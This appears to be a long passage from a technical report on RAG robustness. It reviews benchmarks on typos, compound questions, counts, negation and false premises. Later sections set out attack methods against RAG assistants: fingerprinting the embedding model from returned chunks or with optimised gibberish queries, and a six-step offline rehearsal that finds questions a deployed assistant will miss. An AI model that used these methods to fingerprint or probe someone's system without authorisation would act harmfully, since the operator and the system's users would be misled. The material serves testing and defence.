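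Perçin and colleagues conclude that BM25 withstands typing errors better than dense retrieval, but their figures only partly support this. With errors in 25% of the words, BM25 lost 52% of its original score on Google queries, while BGE lost 47%. On biomedical questions, BM25 lost 34% and BGE 23%. BM25 did slightly better only on the two-passage questions. Its larger losses elsewhere are unsurprising, since BM25 cannot match a misspelled word, while an embedding model can still use parts of it.

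Typing errors could therefore weaken the protection that keyword search gives to rare names. If a product correctly answers questions about the Marlow Lane depot, an attacker could ask about "Marlwo Lane" instead. That failure would embarrass the operator less, though, because the operator can point to the misspelling. Synonyms don't give the operator that excuse, and they also defeat word matching, as the version of LIMIT with replaced words showed.

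### Did the search fail, or the language model?

To find out whether the damage arises in the search or in the language model, Perçin and colleagues measured how much each change lowered a question's search score and final answer score, and correlated the two drops. They also measured how much each change lowered the answer score when they gave the language model the right passages directly, without a search, and correlated this drop with the drop in the full system.

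On Google queries with BGE and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss in final answers correlated at 0.27 to 0.40 with the loss in search, but only at 0.03 to 0.15 with the loss when the model had the right passages, so most of the identifiable damage came from failed retrieval. On biomedical questions, typing errors again did harm mainly through the search. For padded biomedical questions, however, the correlation was 0.05 with the loss in search and 0.35 with the loss when the model had the right passages. Padding apparently worsened the model's answers even when retrieval succeeded.

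These correlations are all fairly weak, and the language models had only seven or eight billion parameters. A larger model would probably handle padding better, but it would have no such advantage when retrieval missed the relevant text, unless it could answer from its training.

*RARE*, a 2025 benchmark by Zeng, Cao and colleagues, contains 48,322 questions about company filings, economic surveys and US housing programmes. Changes to the questions include misspelled characters, typos, synonyms, altered grammar and added irrelevant information. A 2026 test of the same name, which covers collections of similar documents, is unrelated.

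The benchmark's query robustness score is the share of reworded questions that a language model answers correctly when it is always given the correct passage, so it doesn't measure search. In tests on 6,000 of the questions, GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.645, and Llama-3.1-8B lowest, at 0.549. The main results don't include a matching score for the original wording, so it is unclear how many of GPT-4.1's errors come from the rewording rather than from hard questions or overly strict automatic marking. A separate retrieval score uses real search results but with the original questions, so neither score measures how often rewording a question causes a retrieval miss.

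### Systems that write their own searches

In adaptive RAG, the language model decides whether to search and writes the search queries itself, often several in a row, so it could correct a badly worded question before searching. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*. They took 500 questions from each of six datasets and made six versions of each question: informal, hard to read, phrased as a statement, phrased as a command, misspelled, and ungrammatical. Some rewrites by people brought the total to about 22,000 questions.

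Misspelling generally did the most harm. On questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model QwQ-32B with BM25 search answered 63.4% correctly in the original wording and 50.6% with spelling errors. With the dense retriever Contriever, misspellings lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 45.8%, and rewrites by people lowered it slightly more. The spelling errors were severe; one question read "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri (1996 Film )?"

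Some of the loss occurred because the model did not search. In up to 9.4% of cases with spelling errors, it answered from what it learned in training when it needed the documents. In other cases it searched for the wrong thing. One question asked which of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. When a person reworded this question, the model's first two searches were almost the same as before and found useful articles. By the fourth, it was searching for the director of a "korean movie", although neither version mentioned Korea.

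Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain in which unusual wording makes searches drift, so they miss documents and the model answers wrongly. The evidence for this chain is correlational, and missed documents correlate only weakly with lost accuracy (0.20). The two language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably correct most of these misspellings. The example of the two films would still apply whenever a model misinterprets its first results and bases the next search on them.

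### Two questions, one vector

Suppose an employee asks the handbook assistant, "When do taxi claims lapse, and where can I park a motorbike?" Unless the system splits the question, it embeds both parts as one vector. In a simplified three-dimensional space, suppose the taxi part points along (1, 0, 0), the motorbike part points along (0, 1, 0), and the chunk that answers each part points in the same direction as that part. If the employee asks each part separately, the right chunk scores 1.

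For the combined question, suppose the encoder averages the two parts and scales the result to length 1. This gives about (0.71, 0.71, 0), which scores 0.71 with each answer chunk. A vague chunk about getting to work, at (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), scores

$$0.71\times0.6+0.71\times0.6\approx0.85$$

The vague chunk scores higher than both answer chunks, though it answers neither part of the question. If the collection has two chunks like it and k is 2, they fill the results and the search misses both facts. The problem grows with the number of parts, because with $n$ unrelated parts each answer chunk scores $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 for three parts and 0.5 for four.

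A better vector exists even in this example. One that points along (1, 1, −1) would score 0.58 with each answer and only about 0.39 with the vague chunk. The failure therefore happens because the encoder produces the wrong vector, not because of the dimension limit on sets of documents.

Real encoders process all the words of a question together, so they can give some parts more weight than others instead of averaging them. *Reading a Legal Question Word by Word* (2026), which examines 2,144 Vietnamese legal headlines, nevertheless finds that the vectors of a compound question's parts approximate its vector well, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. It recommends searching for the first part and then separately for the second, which suggests that the first part has more influence.

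Unequal weights change which answer the search misses. If the taxi part in the example counts twice as much as the motorbike part, the question scores 0.89 with the taxi answer, 0.80 with the vague chunk and 0.45 with the motorbike answer. The search now finds the taxi answer but misses the motorbike answer by a wider margin. An attacker could use this by asking an easy question first and the important one second, although nobody has tested how reliably this works.

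Shah and colleagues explain that training can also pull a question's vector toward the average of its relevant documents, because when those documents lie far apart, a single vector near their centre keeps the overall error low. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Embeddings*, found that every retriever they tested did worse when the target documents were further apart. Their alternative, which produces several vectors per question, did four times as well as a single vector on artificial data, but only 4% and 21% better on two sets of real questions. The effect is therefore probably real in ordinary text, but much smaller than the three-dimensional example suggests.

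### RAGProbe's combined questions

The best-known failure rates for combined questions come from *RAGProbe* (Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early testing tool. The tool takes passages from a collection and has a language model write questions of six fixed types, called scenarios. GPT-4 wrote five of the types, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 wrote the sixth, questions that the documents don't answer. A language model then marks the answers. The study ran 180 questions through five open-source RAG programs: Quivr, Danswer, Ragflow, Verba and Rag-stack. The documents came from three datasets of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and ordinary web pages.

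| Scenario | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| A number from one document | 45% |
| A date or time from one document | 40% |
| A multiple-choice question | 29% |
| Three questions in one, answers in one document | 78% |
| Three questions in one, answers in several documents | 91% |
| A question the documents do not answer | 65% |

Each combined question asked for three unrelated facts, such as the site of the 1924 Winter Olympics, the producer of an album's third track and the first member of baseball's 50 home run club. An answer failed if any of the three parts was missing or wrong, which makes a high failure rate likely even if combining questions adds no difficulty. If a program fails 40% of single questions and the three parts are independent, it gets all three right with probability $0.6^3$, or about 22%, and so fails about 78% of the time.

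The same calculation for each program uses the average of its failure rates on numbers and dates:

| Program | One fact | Three facts, if independent | Three facts, one document | Three facts, several documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quivr | 18.5% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Danswer | 36.5% | 74% | 70% | 70% |
| Ragflow | 46.5% | 85% | 80% | 97% |
| Verba | 36.5% | 74% | 40% | 90% |
| Rag-stack | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

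Only Quivr did far worse on both types of combined question than its single-fact results would predict. Ragflow and Verba also did somewhat worse than expected when the facts were in several documents, but each figure is based on only 30 questions. Overall, the 78% failure rate is about what three separate chances to fail would produce, and the 91% rate suggests that failure is somewhat more likely when the facts are in different documents.

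RAGProbe's questions produced a failure rate 51% higher on average than those from RAGAS, an existing toolkit that also generates questions from a collection's documents but doesn't use RAGProbe's scenarios. This is a relative increase. On the three datasets, the failure rates were 37%, 37% and 42% with RAGAS questions and 60%, 53% and 62% with RAGProbe's, an increase of 16 to 23 percentage points.

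This gain came entirely from the combined and unanswerable questions. RAGProbe's single-document questions (the first three rows of the scenario table) exposed failures 38% of the time on average, about as often as the RAGAS questions did. The baseline also lacked a valid reference answer for 24 of its 180 questions.

Sivasothy and colleagues ran a significance test that gave p-values of 0.25 across the datasets (three pairs) and 0.0625 across the programs (five pairs), and they accept that the difference could be due to chance. But those are the lowest p-values the test can give with so few pairs. It could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold however large the gain was, so it provides little evidence either way.

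RAGProbe evaluates only each program's final answers, so its failure rates don't distinguish retrieval misses from mistakes by the language model. Three of the programs used versions of GPT-3.5, which often left out parts of long answers. The failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

### Chains, counts and complete lists

Some questions contain only one request but need several facts to answer. *Covering the Unseen* (2026) gives the example of asking who served as vice president under the president who signed the Voting Rights Act. The system has to find that Johnson signed the act and that Humphrey was his vice president. The question's vector lies closer to passages about the signing, and those can fill all five places in the results. Neither "Johnson" nor "Humphrey" appears in the question, so BM25 also has little to match for the second fact.

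*Covering the Unseen* calls this a failure of selection rather than recall, because the missing passage is often in the larger pool of candidates from which the system picks its top five. The language model still doesn't receive the passage, as in any other retrieval miss, but an operator may be able to fix the failure by changing how the system selects from the candidates, without replacing the search.

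Questions that ask for a count or a complete list can fail for a simpler reason, which is that the answer depends on more pages than the search returns. Suppose each of the employer's eight offices has its own page about dogs, and someone asks, "How many of our offices allow dogs?" With k at 5, the language model receives at most five of the eight pages, however well the search ranks them. It may then give the count for five offices as if it covered all eight. The same limit affects a question about which office has the longest deadline for expenses. If the search returns five of the eight deadline pages more or less at random, it leaves out the right one about three times in eight.

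The usual hit rate misses such failures because it counts a success whenever at least one relevant chunk is retrieved. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* measures more directly how much evidence a question needs. This 2026 benchmark has 362 questions about 45 research papers, and each question asks for every item that meets some condition. The full answer has more than five items for 165 of the questions, and the longest has 29. Each item needs its own piece of evidence, so a system that retrieves five chunks would often fail on these 165 questions unless some chunks contained evidence for several items.

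Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark for questions about whole collections, which ask for counts, extremes, sorted lists and top-ten lists. Their proposed system passes the final calculation to a separate program, which can count reliably once it has the right entries. This makes sense because a language model can miscount even when it has all eight office pages.

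Questions that ask for a count or a list are probably the easiest way for an attacker to get a wrong answer from a system with a fixed k. The attacker needs no knowledge of the embedding model and hardly any of the documents, but has to avoid asking for totals that the documents state outright. If the handbook's first page says "five of our eight offices allow dogs", the system can answer the counting question by retrieving that sentence.

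### Negation

Negation changes the meaning of a sentence but barely changes its words. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) is the standard test of whether search models account for negation. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation and two questions, one for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing scores 25%.

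van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word matching, a forerunner of BM25) | 2.0% |
| DPR | 6.5% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Jina reranker v2 | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, ranking the two documents | 70.1% |
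| o3-mini, ranking the two documents | 77.3% |

A model that ignores negation will usually rank the same document first for both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong and receives no credit. A score below 25% therefore doesn't mean that a model tends to rank the wrong document first. Models that read the question and document together do much better than those that embed them separately.

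Training an embedding model on NevIR, a negation test, raised its score to about 50%, but the improvement didn't carry over to another negation test, and the model got much worse at ordinary web searches. After training, it often ranked passages about the wrong well-known person above those that matched the name in the question.

Newer embedding models still have trouble distinguishing opposite claims. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse one claim in each document, producing about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. For example, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a recent Jina model did so in 56%, both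 close to chance. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%.

Abrishamchian and colleagues present this as evidence that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. The edit does affect BM25 more strongly, but perhaps only because it removed a word that appears in the question. The questions came from an existing benchmark and weren't rewritten to ask for one version or the other, so favoring the original isn't necessarily correct.

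A search that can't tell two opposite documents apart will often return both, so it still finds the one the user wanted. The clearest evidence comes from ExcluIR, a set of 3,452 questions that ask for one thing and exclude another, such as the location of one airport "without bringing up" a second. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) ran these questions against 90,406 documents with four embedding models. The wanted document was in the top five results for about 94% of questions with every model, but the excluded document was also in the top five for 73% to 89% of questions.

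Kim and colleagues made excluded documents appear less often by subtracting part of each document's similarity to the excluded topic from its score. With a weight of 0.3, the excluded document appeared for only 39% to 54% of questions, and the search still returned the wanted one about as often as before. The method can also lower the wanted document's score if that document mentions the excluded topic, as when a film's page lists an actor the user wanted to leave out.

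The 94% is high partly because the questions tend to name the thing being sought. Negation is more likely to cause a miss when nothing else distinguishes the right document from the others. Suppose 20 handbook pages discuss expenses, 19 about what staff can claim and one about what they can't. If the search scores all 20 about equally for "Which expenses can't I claim?", the right page has only a one in four chance of being in the top five. So an attacker would do better to ask about a rare exception to a common rule than to exclude a named item.

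### False premises

A question has a false premise when it assumes something untrue. "Why do taxi claims lapse after 90 days?" is an example, since the handbook sets the limit at 45. The search may well find the right sentence anyway, because the question shares most of its words and the wrong number will probably change the embedding only slightly. The language model then has to correct the user. If it generates a reason for the 90-day limit instead, the failure is in the model's answer rather than the search.

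Other false premises aren't corrected anywhere in the documents. If the employer has never offered company cars, the handbook may not mention them. There is then no chunk to retrieve for "Which form do I need for a second company car?", so a wrong answer isn't a retrieval miss. RAGProbe's unanswerable questions are the closest equivalent among its scenarios. The programs should have said that they didn't know, but they failed to do so properly in 65% of cases. Danswer failed on all 30 of these questions because it answered from the language model's training. But the questions didn't assume anything false, so they don't show how much harder it is to abstain when a premise is misleading.

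An attacker who wants the system to write any false statement can supply one in the question's premise. If the system repeats it, that is weak evidence that the search fails to find relevant documents.

### The question types in RAGET

Giskard, which makes tools for testing AI systems, offers one called RAGET that generates test questions. Giskard's *Generate business tests with RAGET* lists seven question types and the parts of a RAG system that each is supposed to test. These parts include the generator, which is the language model that writes the answer; the rewriter, which some systems use to reword the question before the search; and the router, which sorts questions by what the user wants.

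| Type | Giskard's example | Parts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | What is the capital of France? | Generator, retriever, router |
| Complex | What is the capital of the country of Victor Hugo? | Generator |
| Distracting | The simple question, preceded by "Italy is beautiful but" | Generator, retriever, rewriter |
| Out of scope | What are hemoglobin levels? | Generator, retriever, rewriter |
| Situational | The simple question, preceded by "I am planning a trip to Europe" | Generator |
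| Double | What is the capital and the population of France? | Generator, rewriter |
| Conversational | A first message about France, then "What is its capital city?" | Rewriter |

To write a simple question, RAGET starts from one document and adds similar ones as context, up to four by default, according to Giskard's *Question generation reference*. A language model then writes the question and a reference answer from these documents. For a complex question, RAGET writes a simple one and makes it more complicated.

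Simple questions are ordinary requests for facts that the documents contain. Of the RAGET question types, they are the closest to the lookups in the section on rare names. Giskard's *Hallucination & Misinformation* lists them among the probes of its vulnerability scan, along with complex and situational questions. A wrong answer to a plain factual question therefore counts as a weakness worth reporting, even though the question contains no trick.

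According to Giskard's *RAGET Testset Generation*, the tool uses its list of question types and the parts they test to identify which part may be weak. This can only be a rough guide, because a wrong answer to a simple question could come from any of three parts. The complex example is supposed to test only the generator, but if the documents don't name France and Victor Hugo together, the search will struggle to find the right passage. Giskard also assigns situational questions, which add background about the user, to the generator alone, but in Perçin and colleagues' tests, padding a question with useless detail made the search worse.

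RAGET needs the documents to generate its questions, so it suits a tester or an employee with a copy of the handbook. An outsider could still write questions of the same types by hand.

### Separating misses from hard questions

An operator can find the cause of a failure by putting the right chunks into the prompt and asking again. If the answer is now correct, the problem was in the search or in how the system assembled the prompt. If it is still wrong, the language model couldn't answer the question.

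An attacker can't do this but can ask about each part separately. Suppose the assistant fails on the question about taxi claims and motorbike parking. If it answers each part correctly on its own, the search can find both facts, and combining them caused the failure. If it also fails on taxi claims alone, the attacker has probably found an ordinary retrieval miss that the combined question made harder to see. For the question about dogs, the attacker can ask about each office in turn. If all eight answers are correct, the search can find every fact, and the count failed because of the fixed k or the model's arithmetic.

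The shorter question is usually more useful to the attacker. An operator can dismiss a wrong count, or a muddled answer to three questions asked at once, as a known weakness of language models, but will have much more trouble explaining why an assistant can't find a deadline in its own handbook.

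## What an attacker can learn about the system, and how that guides the next question

An attacker can choose questions much better with a copy of the system to test them on. To build one, the attacker needs the documents, or similar ones, and the same embedding model. Operators rarely disclose which model they use, but the search results can reveal it. Different models often return different chunks for the same question, so an attacker who can see the chunks can compare them with the results of known models.

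### Ruling out models one question at a time

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) assumes that the documents are public, so the attacker can index the same collection with every candidate model, and that the system's real model is one of the candidates. The attacker sees which documents the system returns, but not their order.

To compare the system with a candidate, the attacker calculates the Jaccard index of the two sets of results:

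$$J=\frac{|S_v\cap S_c|}{|S_v\cup S_c|}$$

$S_v$ is the set of documents from the real system and $S_c$ is the set from the candidate. Suppose the handbook assistant returns the pages on hotels, meals and the company card, while a candidate returns hotels, meals and mileage. The two sets contain four different pages and share two of them, so $J$ is 0.5. The right model would have returned the same three pages and scored 1, so the attacker rules this candidate out. A score of 1 doesn't prove a match, since different models often return the same pages for an easy question.

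A question's elimination score is the number of candidates it rules out. The best questions rule out every wrong candidate at once, and the attacker can look for them in advance by running the candidates on possible questions and comparing the results.

Questions that tell retrieval models apart are common. Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open models on about 7,400 web passages, using 7,433 questions written by a language model. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of the questions (17%) told all 13 models apart. With five documents, 4,547 (61%) did, because a longer list gives the models more chances to differ. Input with no sensible answer worked even better. All 11 strings of random letters and all 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" separated the models. In AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG program, the language model usually refused to answer the random letters, but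 the program still showed the retrieved chunks.

When the real system had a reranker and the candidates didn't, the number of successful questions rose from 1,249 to 1,860. This increase is misleading because the test compared the system only with wrong models. A reranker also changes the right model's results, so an attacker who copied that model without the reranker would probably see a mismatch and rule it out too.

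### Hiding weak matches

One possible defence is for the system to drop any document whose similarity score is below a fixed threshold. The table shows how many of the 7,433 questions still separated all 13 models.

| Minimum similarity | Three documents returned | Five documents returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 4,547 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 4,545 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 2,244 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 721 |
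| 0.75 | 8 | 35 |

With a threshold of 0.50 or higher, none of the random strings or instructions worked. But the same threshold affects each model differently. At 0.75, the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 found only 39% of the relevant passages in its top 1,000 results, down from 97%. That threshold did not reduce what e5-large-v2 found, because nearly all of its scores are above 0.75, and it still returned an average of 998.6 documents out of 1,000.

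The table probably overstates the protection. A question counts only if it separates every pair of models, and two models that both return nothing look identical. A system running e5-large-v2 would still return full results, so an attacker could recognise it.

The assumption of a public collection is a bigger obstacle to this attack. An outsider can't index a private staff handbook with 13 models.

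### Twenty questions about one topic

Garra and colleagues drop both assumptions. They tested their method, TellTail, on 53 embedding models. The attacker had only 19 of them, so the correct verdict for the other 34 was "unknown". The attacker also had no copy of the main collection, MS MARCO's 8.8 million web passages.

When the interface shows passages, the attacker asks 20 questions and pools all the passages returned. The attacker then runs the same questions against this pool with each candidate model. The pool is enough because it contains every passage that the real system ranked highest. Removing other passages doesn't change their scores, so the right model should rank them highest again. The attacker accepts a candidate only if its results match the real system's on all 20 questions. If no candidate matches, the attacker reports "unknown". If several match, the attacker gives no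 verdict, which counts as a failure.

| What the attacker sees | Questions asked | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more passages, in order | 20, random or on one topic | 100% |
| Up to 50 passages, unordered | 20 random | At most 58% |
| Three passages, unordered | 20 on one topic | 69.8% |
| Five passages, unordered | 20 on one topic | About 95% |
| Answer only | 190 optimised | 92.5% |
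| Answer only, in OpenWebUI | 190 optimised | 83.0% |

An attacker who asked nothing and always answered "unknown" would be right for 34 of the 53 models, or 64%. Random questions with unordered results did worse, because several candidates often matched and left the attacker without a verdict. The 69.8% for three passages represents only three more correct verdicts than always answering "unknown". With ten unordered passages, however, the one-topic questions could identify all 19 known models without mistaking any unknown model for a known one.

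### Why a narrow topic tells more

The random questions included one about where spiny lobsters live and one about the kind of cancer Henrietta Lacks had. If each question brings back five passages, the pool has five about lobsters, five about Lacks, and so on. Any reasonable candidate model that searches this pool for lobsters picks the same five passages. The models may rank those five differently, so random questions work when the attacker can see the order, but without the order the results are identical.

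The one-topic questions were all about Harry Potter. They produce a pool of up to 100 passages about the same characters and events, and dozens of these could plausibly answer a question about Hagrid's role at Hogwarts. Each model has to choose five from many similarly relevant passages, so small differences between models change which ones they return.

A second test supports this explanation. In a collection of about 2,400 medical passages, even random questions were enough to identify every model once the interface showed more than five unordered passages. The whole collection is about one subject, so its passages compete for the top results whatever the question. A staff handbook is similar, with many pages about claims, leave and deadlines. If the handbook assistant lists its sources and the attacker's candidates include its model, twenty ordinary questions about expenses would probably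 be enough to identify that model.

### When the passages are hidden

If the interface shows only the answer, the attacker can't compare the retrieved passages. For this case, Garra and colleagues used optimised queries. These contain computed text that steers the search toward an unrelated topic if the system uses one particular embedding model, but has little effect with other models. If the answer turns to that topic, the system probably uses that model.

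The attack gave the right answer for 49 of the 53 models in a simple test system and for 44 in OpenWebUI. Most of the drop occurred because OpenWebUI rewrites questions before searching, which can remove part of the computed text. Its reranker made almost no difference. The attack needs ten queries for each of the 19 candidates, and many of these queries look like gibberish, so an operator who reads the logs could easily spot it.

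Neither paper tested systems that combine semantic search with BM25 keyword search. Keyword search would add passages that the embedding model didn't choose. The correct candidate model might then fail to match the results, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the model is unknown.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Once the attacker knows the model, most of the search for weak questions can happen offline. The procedure has six steps:

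1. Collect the documents. An employee may have the whole handbook. An outsider may find a published version, or handbooks from similar employers.
2. Cut the documents into chunks of about the same size as the real ones, and embed them with the same model.
3. Write many questions that the documents answer, and mark the chunk that contains each answer. A language model can do most of this work.
4. Run every question through the copy and record the rank of the marked chunk.
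5. Keep the questions whose chunk ranks far below the top k.
6. Put those questions to the real system and check each reply against the known answer.

An attacker could try 5,000 questions on the copy and send only the best 20 to the real system, so the operator would see very little of the attack. A tester can run the same procedure on the real index, where the fourth step already shows which questions the search fails to answer.

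The fifth step requires a low rank because the copy is never exact. In the handbook example, the taxi chunk ranks sixth. If the attacker's program cuts one page differently, the chunk could rank fifth or seventh in the copy. Such a small difference is unlikely to move a chunk from 60th into the top five.

### What an incomplete copy can predict

A copy with only some of the documents can still predict misses reliably. In dense retrieval, a chunk's score depends only on the chunk and the question. If five chunks outrank the right one in the copy, the same five will outrank it in the real system, provided the model and the chunks are the same. The missing documents can only push the right chunk further down. A predicted miss therefore holds, but a predicted hit may turn into a miss. (This doesn't apply to BM25, whose word weights depend on the whole collection. A reranker could also rescue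 the right chunk if the first search fetches more than k.)

The attacker can estimate the chunk's real rank from a partial copy of the collection. Suppose an employee has a random 500 of the handbook's 2,000 chunks, and the right chunk ranks third among them. Two chunks in that quarter of the handbook outrank it, so about eight in the whole handbook should. Its real rank is then about ninth, so a search with k = 5 would miss it in the full handbook even though the same search finds it in the partial copy.

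Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured how search results change when a collection grows. They ran 100 questions against about 7,920 documents, added another 1,980 and ran the questions again. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 documents remained in the top 50, and their order relative to each other didn't change. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection and took about 20% of the places, as expected if they were as relevant as the old ones. With an HNSW index, the share that remained ranged from 64% to 92% across questions.

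Documents that are only similar to the real ones are much less useful. Another employer's handbook has different pages competing with the right one in the search results, so a question that fails there may not fail on the real handbook. The attacker also doesn't know the right answer for the real handbook, so they can't always tell whether the assistant got it wrong. They can use the similar documents to guess which kinds of facts are hard to find, but not to confirm that a particular question will fail.

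### If the copy uses the wrong model

An attacker who skips the identification step, or gets it wrong, has to rehearse with a different embedding model from the system's. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compared the top ten results of 19 embedding models on five collections. Most pairs had a Jaccard index below 0.5, the level at which two lists of ten share between six and seven chunks. Agreement was lower on larger collections. The open model most similar to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had an index of only 0.18 with it in a collection of 171,000 documents, which means the two shared about three of their top ten chunks.

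Three open models, bge-large, UAE-Large and mxbai-embed-large, returned similar enough results to substitute for each other, even on the large collections. Models from the same family also tended to return more similar results than unrelated ones, though not always. These comparisons average only 25 questions per collection, so small differences between pairs of models mean little.

Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement in a collection of 5,000 documents. The models BGE and E5 shared 54% of their top 50 results, and each shared less than half with a Qwen model. The Qwen model may have agreed less because, judging by its name, it was a general language model not trained for search.

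Two models can return different chunks and still miss the same fact, so low agreement on the top ten doesn't show whether rehearsal works with the wrong model. If the taxi chunk ranks 40th in one model and 70th in another, it makes no difference to the attacker which five pages about hotels and meals come first. It is more relevant to compare which questions each model fails on.

*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* compares the hardest 10% of questions for each retriever. It finds several groups of models that do poorly on similar questions, including some built on quite different language models. SPLADE-v3, which represents text as weighted words rather than a dense vector, also shares relatively many hard questions with most dense retrievers. Testing questions on a different retriever from the target's can therefore be of some use to an attacker, but how much depends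 on the two retrievers.

Types of question that defeat one retriever may transfer to others better than individual questions do. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) tests whether retrievers find the same scientific paper when questions ask about different aspects of it. For every retriever tested, questions about a paper's experiments were harder than questions about its motivation. An attacker who lacks the target's retrieval model could test questions on several other models, keep the ones that all of them miss, and look for what those questions have in common.

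Even with the right model, an attacker can't reliably predict which questions will fail if the system rewrites them before searching. HyDE, one way to expand a question, has a language model write an imaginary answer and searches with that text. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* finds that the questions on which expansion methods such as HyDE do poorly are largely different from those on which their underlying retrievers do poorly. To test questions on a copy of such a system, the attacker would have to reproduce the rewriting step too, and a language model may rewrite the same question differently each time.

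None of these studies measured how often a question that misses on a copy also misses on the real system. When the copy uses the same model and chunks, the way the search works gives attackers strong reason to test questions on it first. For less exact copies, the evidence that this helps is indirect.

### Predicting failure without the answer

Rehearsal requires knowing which chunk holds the answer. Query performance prediction tries to estimate, without that knowledge, how well a search will do. Some predictors use only the question and general statistics about its words, such as how rare they are on average. Others also use the search results. One of these, NQC, measures how widely the scores of the top results vary. If a few passages stand out, the search has probably found something specific. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) also tests two simpler signals for neural search: the score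 of the top result and how widely the top results are scattered in the embedding space.

These predictions are generally weak. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (2025) reports that predictors don't correlate highly with actual search performance, and that those designed for word-based search do even worse on neural search. Predictors designed for dense retrieval don't solve the problem. The study's neural systems were SPLADE and a multi-vector model, so the results may not apply exactly to ordinary embeddings.

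Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, provide figures for E5, an ordinary embedding model. They predicted how much the retrieved passages would improve an answer, defined as

$$\text{gain}=\log\frac{\text{answer quality with passages}}{\text{answer quality without passages}}$$

If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, for example, the gain is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The table shows how strongly four predictors correlated with the real gain across three sets of questions, two language models and three measures of quality.

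| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Average rarity of the question's words | −0.08 to 0.05 |
| Spread of the passages' scores (NQC) | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Text of the question and passages, after training | 0.21 to 0.50 |
| The same, plus the answers with and without passages | 0.50 to 0.89 |

The question's words alone predicted almost nothing. A correlation of 0.2, near the top of NQC's range, accounts for 4% of the variation in gain. The trained predictors did much better, but each learned from 24,000 questions with known answers.

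If the language model already knows the answer, the gain is near zero even when the search finds the right passage, so gain differs from retrieval success. This difference may also explain why word rarity looks useless here even though dense retrieval clearly struggles with rare names. The search finds passages about rare subjects less often, but those passages help more when it does find them, so the two effects could cancel out.

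Combining several weak predictors may not help much. *Combining Query Performance Predictors* (2025) finds that most predictors based on the question alone correlate with each other, so using another adds little information. Predictors based on search results overlap less.

An attacker who has a copy of the documents doesn't need any of this, because they can use it to check the right chunk's rank directly. Without a copy, an attacker is better off relying on known blind spots, such as rare names and minor facts on unrelated pages, than on a general score for each question.

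### Writers who could watch the system

People have also written difficult questions by hand while watching a system's output. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited writers from Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get steadily easier. As a writer typed, the screen showed the system's five best guesses and highlighted the words that influenced them most. 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search engine that matches words and 406 against a neural network.

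In one example, a writer wanted a question whose answer was the composer Johannes Brahms. The first draft named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the system answered correctly. The writer saw that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the next draft replaced the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The system then guessed Chopin. When the system later recognised the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", the writer replaced it with the German title.

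Wallace and colleagues examined 100 of the questions to see what made them hard. Rewording was the most common tactic, found in 38%, while 26% used clues the system had never seen and 25% required several steps of reasoning. The unseen clues don't correspond to retrieval misses, because the system had no source for them. The questions were no harder for human players, who answered 89.7% of a sample correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary questions.

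Questions written against the search engine also lowered the accuracy of systems the writers had never seen. One such neural network's accuracy fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4%. Questions written against the neural network, however, barely affected the search engine. This suggests that questions developed on one system can work against another, but not equally well in both directions. These systems are far older than current embedding models, so the direction that transfers better may well be different today.

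Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, repeated the exercise with a screen that showed writers passages from both a word-matching search and DPR. Writers could see which passage had revealed the answer and reword the question to avoid retrieving it. Twelve teams wrote 399 questions, and 184 edited ones went into a contest between people and machines.

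Of the 184 questions, 163 defeated every machine, but 73 of those also defeated every human team. Some were too vague to have a clear answer, such as one about a film featuring "one of the most popular and well-known icons in video games". Only 57% of the questions by trivia experts and 38% of those by college students were acceptable. The count of 163 also appears to conflict with another table, in which ChatGPT, one of the machines, answered about a third of the questions correctly. At most about two thirds could then have defeated every machine. The two tables may cover different sets of questions.

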